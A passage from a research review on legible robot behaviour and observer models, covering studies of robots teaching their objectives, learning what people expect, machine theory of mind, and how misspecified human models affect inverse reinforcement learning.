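In some recent work, the robot guides the people teaching it. In the user study in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm tells people in ordinary language which feature of the task it is uncertain about before asking for demonstrations. The study compares this with a request alone and with a request made after the robot shows its current behaviour, and uses IRL to measure how much each set of demonstrations improves the learned reward. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) examines how a robot's guidance changes people's teaching, including when they later teach a similar task without that guidance.

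*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) instead changes how the robot interprets demonstrations. The method assumes that the teacher has a policy in mind but demonstrates it imperfectly. The robot therefore considers actions the teacher may have intended as well as those it observed, and looks for the policy that makes the choice in each state as definite as possible. This treats an odd action as a mistake, whereas people in the experiments by Ho and colleagues made odd moves on purpose.

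### Robots that teach people their objectives

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, treated the robot as a teacher and the person as its learner. They wanted passengers to be able to anticipate what a self-driving car would do, even in traffic they had never seen it handle. The car always drives optimally for its own reward function, without exaggerating its movements, and the method chooses which situations to show. A car changing lanes on an empty road would drive much the same whatever its priorities, but one that speeds up to merge in front of another car reveals how it weighs safety against efficiency.

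The reward is a weighted sum of five features, including distance to the other car, acceleration and turning. The observer model assigns a probability to every set of weights and updates these probabilities after each example. At each step, the method adds the example that most increases the model's probability for the correct weights, up to ten examples.

The simplest learner would reject any set of weights for which the observed trajectory isn't perfectly optimal. For this learner, the method chose a single example, because in that situation every other candidate would have produced an at least slightly different path. A person could hardly notice such small differences. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the observed path with the best path for each candidate, and tried three measures of the distance between them:

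- *Reward-based*: how much less reward the observed path earns under the candidate weights.
- *Euclidean*: how far apart the two paths are on average.
- *Strategy-based*: whether both paths follow the same broad strategy, such as merging in front or merging behind.

The modelled learner could either reject candidates beyond a certain distance or make candidates gradually less probable as the distance grew. These two rules are equivalent for the strategy-based measure, so there were five different models.

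In an online study, 161 people who passed an attention check watched examples chosen with one of these models or with the exact one. In each of six new situations, they then picked which of four trajectories the car would take and rated their confidence. The more confident they were, the more a correct answer added to their score and the more a wrong answer subtracted from it.

The Euclidean model that rejects distant candidates did best, and significantly better than exact inference (p = 0.025). Most of the other models did little better than exact inference. The researchers singled out the best model after seeing the results, so its advantage may be partly luck. The reward-based models did worst, although the differences between the three measures fell just short of significance. One of the reward-based models is mathematically equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the Boltzmann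 formula to whole trajectories. Most of the planners described so far rely on that formula, but it was not the best guide to what these people would learn from examples.

Examples chosen with the winning model were also not clearly better than random ones. Another 28 people watched the car in eight random situations and scored lower, but not significantly (p = 0.23).

The reason seems to be how people generalised. People who had seen the car merge only in front of other cars tended to assume it always did. On the tests where it merged behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. An observer doing IRL would not make this mistake, because it could use the weights it inferred from one merge to predict when the car would do the opposite. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly learn rules of behaviour directly, or first predict the strategy and then fill in the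 details.

The researchers then changed the method so that, once further examples would teach the modelled learner little, it added examples of any strategy not yet shown. With this change, people did better than those who saw random situations, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random examples covering every strategy did not significantly beat ordinary random ones (p = 0.159). The paper gives p = 0.07 for the overall effect of covering all strategies, but the accompanying F-value of 1.82 would give about 0.18.

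This study matches the 2018 description more closely than most of the works cited for it, because its machine chooses what to show by modelling a person who does a form of IRL. It also shows that the choice of model matters, and that even the best model needed an addition based on watching how real people learned.

Huang and colleagues suggest adding explanations in words. *Show or Tell?* compares teaching by demonstration with teaching by language in a cooperative game where the teacher and learner sometimes perceived their surroundings differently. These differences harmed teaching by language more, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. Demonstrations may therefore still be useful for a robot whose sensors detect things its passengers can't see, even if it can also explain itself.

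## Where the observer model comes from and what it costs

Huang and colleagues found that people learned a car's priorities better with some observer models than with others, so it matters where a designer gets the model. The table lists the main options, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Source of the model | Data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent's own model | None | The observer sees the task as the agent does |
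| A formula written by hand | None, apart from tests with people | The observer expects efficient behaviour |
| People's labels | Plans with a label for each action | An action makes sense if people can assign it to a task |
| People's comparisons | Pairs of short clips of behaviour | Watching the agent does not change what people expect |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Examples of behaviour | The examples reflect a consistent standard of legibility |
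| Learned prediction | Records of how many agents behaved | People would conclude what the trained system concludes |
| Interactive training | Repeated trials with an observer | Later observers react like the one in training |

### Copying the agent's model or writing one by hand

A planner that already has a model of its task can use it as the observer's model too, without extra work. Persiani and Hellström's mirror agent model does this, and Chakraborti and colleagues list two other planning methods, from 2018 and 2019, that treat the agent's and observer's models as identical. The designer collects no data but has to assume that the observer knows what the agent knows and assigns the same costs to actions.

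*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which this assumption fails. A robot has to darken a room, and it can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be the plan that takes the least effort. An observer model copied from the robot's own would also rank that plan first, so the plan would count as what the people in the room expected.

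A designer who writes the observer model by hand can leave out what the observer doesn't know. Dragan (2015) wrote the model behind legible reaching movements by hand, using the principle of rational action, Bayesian inference and maximum entropy. Chakraborti and colleagues consider this reasonable for motion, where people can be assumed to prefer short paths, but less straightforward for tasks with separate actions. They also note that almost all the planning methods in their survey assume a perfectly rational observer.

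Writing a model by hand shifts some of the work from building it to testing it. Dragan and colleagues needed no data to write down their cost function, but they recruited hundreds of people to test it.

### Learning from people's labels

Zhang and colleagues set out to learn what people expect. Their planner looks for a plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α × distance(π, π*)

Here π* is the plan the person expects, and α sets how much extra cost the robot will accept to bring its plan closer to π*. The person already knows the goal, so the method addresses explicability rather than legibility.

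Because π* is hidden, Zhang and colleagues estimate the distance without reconstructing the expected plan. They assume that people understand a plan by assigning each action to a task, and they train a model to predict these task labels. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes this labelling function as a replacement for a full planning model of the observer.

In one example, a person watches a rover that has to put a box into storage and observe two locations. The rover drives to a box and picks it up, and the person labels both actions "collect". The rover then drives somewhere other than the storage area. The person did not foresee this, but can still label it "observe". When the rover drives straight back, the person can't think of a task this would serve and leaves the label empty. Explicability is the share of actions with a label, so it is 0.75 for these four actions. Predictability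 is the share of steps at which the person correctly foresaw the next task.

A conditional random field, a statistical model for sequences, learns to predict the labels. Its inputs include a description of each action and the state that follows, and it accounts for the relation between neighbouring labels. The planner then favours plans with high predicted scores.

Zhang and colleagues first tested this in simulation, with a fixed rule instead of human labellers. The simulated rovers had hidden errands that made them wander. After training on 1,000 examples, the predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones. This is a wide margin for scores that run from 0 to 1, but plans selected for predicted explicability were still significantly more explicable than plans selected at random, except when the rovers had at most one hidden errand. In another test, plans that accounted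 for predictability averaged 24.6 steps, compared with 23.1 for plans from an ordinary planner.

The test with people used a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but looked the same as the light ones. The plan that took the least effort could therefore involve extra moves with light blocks that looked pointless to anyone watching. The researchers wrote and labelled plans for 23 problems, then swapped the names of the blocks to turn these into about 15,000 training examples. Thirteen people recruited on campus watched videos of the robot solving eight new problems in two ways and labelled each action.

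| | Cheapest plan | Explicable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with a label | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Average rating, out of 10 | 6.92 | 9.65 |

Labels for only 23 problems were enough to produce the highly significant differences in explicability and in ratings. But the conditions were favourable, because Zhang and colleagues chose test problems in which the optimal plan was likely to look odd, and the only label was "building tower", so people only had to decide whether each action helped build the tower.

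The 2018 survey, which shares four authors with the paper, raises two doubts about the approach. First, a person may be able to assign an action to a task without having expected it. Someone might label the rover's detour "observe", for instance, and still have expected a different plan. Second, the survey questions whether a model learned from a crowd is much use with an individual, because people can have very different expectations of the same task. However, Chakraborti and colleagues think models learned from human feedback probably reflect the limits of human planning, which hand-written models usually leave out.

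### Learning from comparisons

Labelling every action is laborious, and it requires a list of tasks. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, ask people only which of two short clips of behaviour is closer to what they expected. Their agent maximises

expected reward − λ × D(p_agent ‖ p_expected)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of trajectories under the agent's policy are from the probabilities the person assigns them. It is zero if the two match. The weight λ sets how much the person's expectations count.

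The expected trajectories depend on two things the agent can't see: what the person believes each action will lead to, and which actions the person thinks the agent will take. Learning these separately would be impractical. Gong and Zhang show that the agent needs only the sum of their logarithms, which they call a surrogate reward:

u = log T_H(s′ | s, a) + log π_H(a | s)

T_H is the person's idea of the transition probabilities, and π_H is the policy the person expects. If u totals U₁ over one clip and U₂ over another, the model assumes that a person picks the first clip as the more expected with probability exp(U₁) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂)). When U₁ is 2 higher than U₂, this probability is 0.88. The learning algorithm adjusts u to fit these probabilities to people's answers as closely as possible. The fit can be only approximate in an environment with random transitions, because Gong and Zhang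 let u depend only on the state and action, while T_H also depends on the next state.

The agent then trains on its ordinary reward plus λ times the sum of u and two entropy terms. One term makes its policy more varied. The other attracts it to places where the outcome of an action is more random, because its choices there make less difference to whether it ends up where the person expected. Other things being equal, the agent would therefore prefer a slippery floor to a dry one, even though its behaviour is meant to be easy to understand.

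In simulated navigation tasks, Gong and Zhang generated the comparisons from a synthetic person with mistaken beliefs. In one task, the person thought the agent could cross sand easily, but it would have got stuck, and the trained agent avoided the sand. In another, the agent could cross sand but was penalised for it, and it crossed as the person expected. The method scored highest on explicability in all four tasks, at 92 to 95, but ordinary reinforcement learning was only 1 to 3 points behind. Gong and Zhang set λ by hand.

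Gong and Zhang ran a study in which a simulated car follows another car on a sleety road and the car in front brakes suddenly. Of 14 people who supplied comparisons, 12 expected braking to work well, although on this road it didn't. An agent trained only on these comparisons braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. An agent trained only on the ordinary reward changed lanes at once. Gong and Zhang's agent braked first and then changed lanes.

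Eleven other people rated the three behaviours. The combined agent averaged 7.6 out of 10, the agent trained on comparisons 5.9 and the agent trained on the ordinary reward 5.0. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037). However, the test treated the ratings as coming from three separate groups, when each person had rated all three agents. With so few raters, the study gives stronger evidence that people have mistaken expectations than that the method handles them well.

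Gong and Zhang assume that watching the agent does not quickly change what people expect. They consider this reasonable for deep-seated biases but less so for someone who lacks information. A person who didn't know about the sleet might revise their expectations after seeing the car slide once.

### Learning a legibility function

Another option is to have experts score how legible each action is. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automate Legibility through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such scores tend to be subjective and inconsistent, and that scoring soon becomes infeasible in complex problems. The largest maze used by Faria and colleagues has 5,625 states, so an expert who scored four moves in each state would have to make 22,500 judgements for every goal.

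Zeng and colleagues instead use IRL to learn the legibility function, which measures how clear the behaviour is. IRL is here a tool for the designer rather than a model of the observer. A multi-objective version learns the reward and legibility functions together and searches for a good balance between them.

This saves experts from assigning numbers, but IRL still has to learn from behaviour. If the agents in the examples never made an extra effort to be clear, the examples would contain little information about legibility. Learning two functions also makes IRL's ambiguity harder to resolve, because a detour might reflect either an unusual reward or an effort to communicate.

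### Machine theory of mind

All these methods rely on some formula for how people or agents choose. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network to predict agents from their past behaviour without such a formula. The network, called ToMnet, has three parts:

- The *character net* reads records of what an agent did in earlier episodes. It turns each record into a list of numbers and adds these lists together to give a summary of the agent's character.
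- The *mental state net* reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with the character summary, and produces a second summary.
- The *prediction net* takes both summaries and the current state. It predicts the agent's next action, which object the agent will end up taking, and how much time it will spend in each square.

The three parts train together on many different agents, and the training rewards accurate predictions about an agent after a few observations. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare this to Bayesian inference, with the network's weights as a prior for how agents generally behave and the summaries as a posterior for a particular agent.

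In one experiment, each agent planned optimally to reach one of four objects on a grid, and a fifth of the agents were heavily penalised for moving. After observing an agent make a long trip to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would go for orange again from anywhere on a new grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would generally take the nearest one again. An observer using inverse planning would draw similar conclusions, but ToMnet made its predictions without first inferring a reward function.

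The false-belief test is based on the Sally-Anne test from developmental psychology. In that test, a child watches someone put an object away and leave, sees the object moved while the person is away, and has to say where the person will look for it. In the grid version, an agent sees its favourite object, walks away to a required checkpoint, and then has to return. The objects may swap places when the agent reaches the checkpoint. The agent can see only two squares in each direction, while ToMnet sees the whole grid.

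The agent became much less likely to turn back towards the old location when the swap happened within view, but turned back as before when it happened out of view. ToMnet correctly predicted both patterns. In a wider set of mazes, ToMnet modelled the limit of the agent's vision as less sharp than it was, and predicted that distant swaps would sometimes affect the agent's next move. The results were much the same when the training had included no swaps.

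Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an implicit grasp of false beliefs can arise just from observing competent agents that see only part of their surroundings, and they do not credit the network's design for this. But a network could also do well on the test just by learning that an agent's next move depends mainly on what has happened near it, without representing beliefs in any richer way. In a further experiment, ToMnet predicted beliefs explicitly, but only after training on agents that reported their own. Rabinowitz and colleagues expect this method will not scale, because real people's beliefs are rarely available as training data.

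ToMnet models agents from the observer's position, but it does not make them legible. A designer would still have to reward an agent for actions that reveal its goal to the network. Even then, the agent might be clear only to the network, because ToMnet can pick up differences that people miss. It separated one kind of agent into those that followed walls on the right and those that followed them on the left, which the researchers had not noticed. An observer model for legibility should miss what people miss, but Rabinowitz and colleagues left the comparison with human judgements to future work.

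Training data for ToMnet was easy to collect because the agents were programs. The deep-learning experiments used 120 trained agents for the training examples and another 120 for testing. Similar data would be harder to collect from people.

### Programs and language models as observer models

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, need to observe much less of each agent's behaviour. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows simple scripts, such as waiting for a green light before crossing, and that people often predict one another without thinking about goals or beliefs. In their method, ROTE, a language model writes many short Python programs that might explain what an agent has done so far. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they predict those actions, as inverse planning does with candidate goals.

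Each program predicts one action per step, and ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and splits ε among the others. If there are six actions and ε is 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. One mistake therefore reduces a program's weight by a factor of 45 relative to a program that predicted correctly.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on a grid where agents followed ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling or collecting green blocks. They compared it with a neural network like the one Rabinowitz and colleagues used, trained on about 900 recorded trajectories. ROTE worked from the trajectory it was observing and predicted the next actions more accurately. Its programs also transferred to a new layout better than the other methods did, though they were less accurate there than in the original layout. The comparison overstates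 the saving in data, because ROTE's language model had already trained on a vast amount of text and code.

In the test with people, ten participants acted out the scripts, and another 25 saw 20 steps of someone's behaviour and predicted the next five. ROTE was about as accurate overall as the 25 people. It did better on repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L shape, and worse on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The test suited ROTE, which looks for scripts, because the first ten participants had been asked to follow them.

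ROTE predicts only actions. To serve as an observer model for legibility, it would have to represent what a person concludes about an agent's goal. Jha and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether the structure of ROTE's programs matches how people reason about other minds.

A language model can also collect information about its observer by talking to them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should build a mental model of its user and use it to help the user understand the language model. The mental model could be as simple as remembering that the user said they know nothing about gravitational waves, or as elaborate as an organised record of what the user has and hasn't understood. Each user supplies the data during the conversation, which would address the doubt raised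 in the survey about applying crowd models to individuals.

The paper argues for a research programme and reports no experiment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that testing the idea will be hard, because each user's replies change what the system does next, making every conversation different. Other language models could play the user to some extent, but the test would then depend on how well they imitate people. The approach also relies on a cooperative model, and Kim and colleagues recommend inspecting a model's internals when it might be deceptive.

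### Training with the observer

A designer can also skip the description of the observer and let the agent learn from the observer's reactions. Busch, Grizou and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, did this with a humanoid robot and 30 people. The person and the robot each had to press a button of the same colour, and the robot chose the colour. Training repeats four steps:

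1. The robot reaches for a button, following its current policy.
2. The person watches and presses the matching button as soon as they feel sure which colour it will be.
3. The robot receives a reward, which is higher if the person was right and the two finished quickly.
4. The learning algorithm changes the policy to make movements with higher rewards more likely.

The reward does not measure legibility, but the robot and the person finish their joint task faster when the robot's movements reveal its target early, because the person can start sooner. Busch and colleagues found that legible motion emerged from this reward alone. The method also discourages movements so exaggerated that they confuse people, because these would slow people down and reduce the reward. Dragan and Srinivasa used a trust region to solve this problem.

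People get used to a robot's movements, so part of any improvement during such training could come from the person. Busch and colleagues found that motion trained with one person was also more legible to others, which indicates that the robot's motion itself had become clearer. How well the improvement carried over depended on how the policy represented movements. The result also suggests that a robot may not need retraining for every new observer, at least for reaching movements. For longer tasks, people's expectations may differ too much for this to hold.

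In *Integrating an Observer in Interactive Reinforcement Learning to Learn Legible Trajectories*, Bied and Chetouani (2020) used a program as the observer instead of a person. The program estimates how likely it is that the agent is heading for its actual goal, and the agent receives this estimate as feedback while it learns. They tested three ways of making the estimate against ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error. In five simulated environments, the feedback made the learned paths significantly more legible.

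A simulated observer can be used for long training runs and costs almost nothing to run. But somebody has to write it, so this kind of interactive training still needs an observer model. The calculated legibility of the paths then measures how well the agent has adapted to a formula, and a separate test would be needed to find out whether people agree with that formula.

### How much interaction costs

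Strouse and colleagues offered their method partly as a way to avoid the cost and danger of interactive training, but they measured neither.

Their own experiments give some idea of how much practice reinforcement learning can require. The agent trained for 100,000 steps to find its way around a grid of 25 squares with two possible goals, and for 250,000 steps in a game with keys and doors. A person watching the grid training at one second per step would have needed about 28 hours. Much of that time would have gone into learning the task, which needs no observer. Faria and colleagues trained their teams to do the task first and to be legible afterwards. Using the same order here would reduce the time a person has to spend watching.

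Busch and colleagues showed that learning with real people is feasible when the policy only has to shape a reach towards a button. The tower study, with labelled plans for 23 problems, and the driving study, with comparisons from 14 people, also used little human input. These counts are a poor substitute for hours or money, and all three tasks were narrow. They still suggest that the time and money that human involvement takes depend heavily on how much the agent has to learn from it, so a general claim that interaction takes too much of either would need figures for a particular task.

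Observer models also differ in how often the work of building them must be repeated. Moving from towers to a kitchen requires learning a new labelling function, because the labels are specific to the task. A hand-written preference for short paths can be reused on a new table without further work, provided that people still expect short paths there.

### How dangerous interaction is

Strouse and colleagues' two examples, expensive robots and financial trading, involve different hazards. A robot that learns by trial and error could hit a person nearby or damage itself or its surroundings, and a trading program could lose money by trying bad strategies in a live market. Training without the observer removes the risk to the observer, but a robot that practises alone can still break. Practising in simulation protects more directly against damage and financial losses, whether or not the simulation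 includes an observer.

People who work near a robot may also come to trust it too much as they get used to its movements, and stand closer than is safe. An agent that becomes easier to understand during training could encourage this, so a robot is not necessarily safe to stand beside just because it has stopped making clumsy exploratory movements.

Zhang and colleagues avoided physical risk by showing their participants videos, and Gong and Zhang avoided it by using a simulated car. Such data may not match what people would say if they were in the same room as the machine. In the tea-making study, people who worked beside HERB judged the predictability of its motion differently from people who only watched videos. In the driving study, the comparisons were safe to collect, but an agent that relied on them alone learned to brake on sleet.

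## When the observer model is wrong

An agent can behave exactly as its observer model recommends and still confuse the person watching, because she may not reason as the model assumes. Misspecification is any such difference between the assumed observer and the real one. Some differences only make her slower to recognise the agent's goal, while others lead her to infer the wrong one.

### How a real observer can differ from the model

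In the two-goal grid, the agent starts at (0, 0), with goal A at (−2, 3) and goal B at (2, 3). The modelled observer assumes the agent has β = 1. The last two columns give the probability assigned to A by the modelled observer and by a real observer who differs from it in one respect.

| The real observer | Moves | Modelled observer | Real observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a less reliable agent (β = 0.5) | Left | 0.88 | 0.73 |
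| Also considers a third goal at (−4, 3) | Left | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Thinks only one step ahead | Left | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Misses the first two moves | Left, left, up | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Doesn't know that obstacles block "up" and "right" at the start | Left | 0.50 | 0.88 |

An observer who expects a less reliable agent than the model assumes needs to see two moves to the left to become as sure of A as the model predicts after one. Each move is still evidence for A, but weaker evidence.

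The extra candidate goal causes a larger error, because moving left fits it exactly as well as it fits A. After a second move to the left, the real observer gives A a probability of 0.50, whereas the modelled observer would give it 0.98. The real observer starts to favour A only when the agent turns upwards, which raises the probability to 0.62.

An agent's moves may carry no signal for an observer with limited computing power. Every first move takes one step and none reaches a goal, so an observer who thinks only one step ahead sees them all as equally good. Chakraborti and colleagues found surprisingly little work on the observer's computing power, and suggested modelling people who plan only to a limited depth.

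The observer who misses the first two moves thinks the agent started at (−2, 0), and a single move upwards tells her little. Lepers and colleagues' planner avoids this problem by assuming that the agent knows what the observer has seen. They consider this realistic particularly when observation is deterministic. A robot may be able to work out from the position of the walls whether a person could see it, but that doesn't establish whether she was looking.

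In the last row, the agent is heading for B, but obstacles leave it only one move. The observer doesn't know about the obstacles, so it becomes fairly sure of the wrong goal. An observer who knew about them would learn nothing about the goal from that move.

Observers can also differ in whether they think the agent is trying to communicate. The grid cannot show this difference because it is symmetric, so an observer who suspects a signal arrives at the same 0.88 after a move to the left. Planners designed to influence beliefs usually have this mismatch built in, because their modelled observer expects an agent that only pursues one of the goals, while the real agent also acts to influence what the observer thinks. Lepers and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's behaviour will therefore probably not match any of the agent types the observer considers.

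### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Suppose a learner assumes that a demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour by a rule f, but the demonstrator really uses a rule g. The learner sees the policy g(R\*), where R\* is the true reward, and settles on a reward R_h that would explain it:

f(R_h) = g(R\*)

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far g can depart from f before R_h is wrong. They were mainly interested in machines that infer people's preferences, but their analysis also applies to two observers of one robot. If f describes how the modelled observer thinks the robot behaves and g how the real observer thinks it behaves, then from the same policy the modelled observer would infer the reward R_h and the real observer would infer R\*.

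Skalse and Abate used two standards for a correct answer. The looser one requires R_h to have the same optimal policies as R\*, and the stricter one requires R_h to rank all policies in the same order as R\*. The table includes the maximum causal entropy model, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random.

| Assumed behaviour | Errors tolerated for the same optimal policies | Errors tolerated for the same ranking |
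|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any behaviour that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model thus tolerates much more error than the assumption of perfect rationality. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) omits this distinction when it summarises the 2022 results. It credits Skalse and Abate with showing that a wrong behavioural model almost always produces an incorrect reward, which fits the stricter standard better than the looser one.

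A wrong β changed the observer's answer on the grid, but it looks harmless in this table because the theorems describe what a learner concludes from unlimited data. With that much data, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward and doesn't change the ranking of policies. Legibility depends on the first few moves, where β affects how quickly the observer becomes confident.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for a similar learner. If the demonstrator's β is β_E and the learner assumes β, the demonstrator's shortfall from the behaviour the learner expects is at most a constant times (β_E/β − 1)². The bound is therefore 0.01 times the constant when β_E differs from β by 10%, and 0.25 times the constant when it differs by 50%. The result requires the rescaled reward to stay within the range the learner considers.

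None of the standard models is robust to errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1. They proved that however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach at least 0.5. They describe such rewards as nearly orthogonal, though by their formula 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. In 2022, they had still expected the inferred reward to be nearly right if the discount factor and transition probabilities were nearly right.

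Even a tiny error in the discount factor can do this. Suppose a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99, but the true one is 1. Adding 990 to any reward function for entering a certain square, and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it on the next step, then makes no difference to the learner, because the later loss is worth 990 now and the two amounts cancel. The learner cannot tell the changed reward function from the original and may settle on it. Without discounting, each visit to the square lowers the total reward by 10, so an agent using the inferred reward would take a long detour to avoid a square that doesn't matter. Larger numbers make the error worse. This happens because different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that this remains true under any model of behaviour,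 even if the learner knows the policy exactly.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. Skalse and Abate proved this for every model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. For example, an agent that barely prefers A and one that barely prefers B both act almost at random, so a slight error in the record of their behaviour can lead a learner to infer the opposite preference. A learner who sees only a sample of behaviour always has a slightly inaccurate record.

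These are worst cases, and they depend on which rewards the observer considers possible. The theorems about discounting and transitions rely on reward functions like the one with the large numbers on a single square. An observer who considers only "reach A" and "reach B" excludes such functions. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the true reward must then be among those that remain. On the grid, a short list of goals rules out strange rewards but can easily omit a third goal.

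### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a pessimistic and an optimistic result about learning rewards from demonstrations. The learner chooses the reward parameters that make the demonstrations most likely under its model of the human.

Hong and colleagues show that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state, but for whom the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are this demonstrator's most likely ones, so the error isn't due to unlucky sampling.

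Hong and colleagues give an example with a single action, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that people who strongly prefer low numbers also have an extremely strong liking for numbers very close to 0.9. The band around 0.9 is so narrow that it hardly affects their behaviour overall. If the one recorded action falls inside the band, a strong preference for low numbers is the best explanation, but a learner that doesn't know about the quirk will take the action as evidence of a preference for high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the data are.

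The optimistic result requires a single set of parameters θ that best explains the data under the true model. Both the true and the assumed policies must also be strongly log-concave in θ, which roughly means that an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises does not become attractive again as it rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under these conditions,

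expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

Here c measures how strongly log-concave the policies are, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues also showed that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

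This result appears to contradict the 2024 theorems because the two papers make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues require a unique answer, which excludes the equivalent rewards that cause the problem in Skalse and Abate's theorems. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique answer and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where strong log-concavity fails, and warn that relying on the bound in such cases could lead to catastrophically bad inferences.

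The limit can also be too loose to be useful. With four actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors that seem to differ only slightly (0.99 and 0.98), the formula guarantees only that the divergence is below 400.

The experiments are more encouraging, because small divergences between the assumed and true policies led to small errors in the inferred reward. In three gridworlds, simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too much about immediate rewards. In the game *Lunar Lander*, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad, some demonstrators misjudged the effect of the engines and others were still learning to fly.

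Hong and colleagues then collected *Lunar Lander* flights from ten people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate the combined flights and gradually moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards this policy. The inferred position became more accurate as the model got closer to the human policy. However, the learner had only one unknown number to infer in each of these tasks, which leaves little room for the ambiguity in the 2024 theorems. The "human" policy was also an average of ten people, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would fit any one of them.

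### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

A learner can also be wrong about whether the demonstrator is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls a person literal if she simply does the task, and pedagogic if she chooses actions to inform the robot. A robot is likewise called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes.

In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human walks on the grass and the pavement half the time each, while a pedagogic human always chooses the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. Suppose the robot starts out thinking both rules equally likely and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, then gives "forbidden" a probability of 2/3, while a pedagogic robot, which assumes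 the human is pedagogic, is certain of it. If the human is pedagogic, the literal robot is right but less confident than it should be. If the human is literal, the grass may still be allowed, in which case the pedagogic robot is certain of something false.

Milli and Dragan proved that the pedagogic robot's mistake is never the less harmful of the two. Their proof covers any game in which the human and robot receive the same payoff, and ranks the four combinations:

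| Robot | Human | Why it does at least as well as the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | The pedagogic robot is the best response to this human |
| Literal | Pedagogic | The human has improved on literal behaviour for this robot |
| Literal | Literal | The literal robot is the best response to this human |
| Pedagogic | Literal | |

The human's teaching must help the literal robot at least as much as literal behaviour would, but it doesn't have to be perfect. The ranking doesn't show how large the differences are, and some may be zero.

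With the roles reversed, this result favours the usual assumption in legible motion. A robot that exaggerates its movement for a person who thinks it is not trying to communicate corresponds to the pedagogic human with the literal robot. The exaggeration should do no harm, as long as it helps that person. The worst case would be a person who looks for signals in the movements of a robot that is simply moving efficiently.

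Milli and Dragan then used data from the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which some of the 60 participants had been asked to do the task and others to teach it. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly, though not significantly, more accurate than the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot had been more accurate.

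People taught less consistently than the model assumed, which explains part of the result. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. In simulations where 70% of people taught and the rest behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This drop was too small to explain the whole result, and Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the model in other, unidentified ways.

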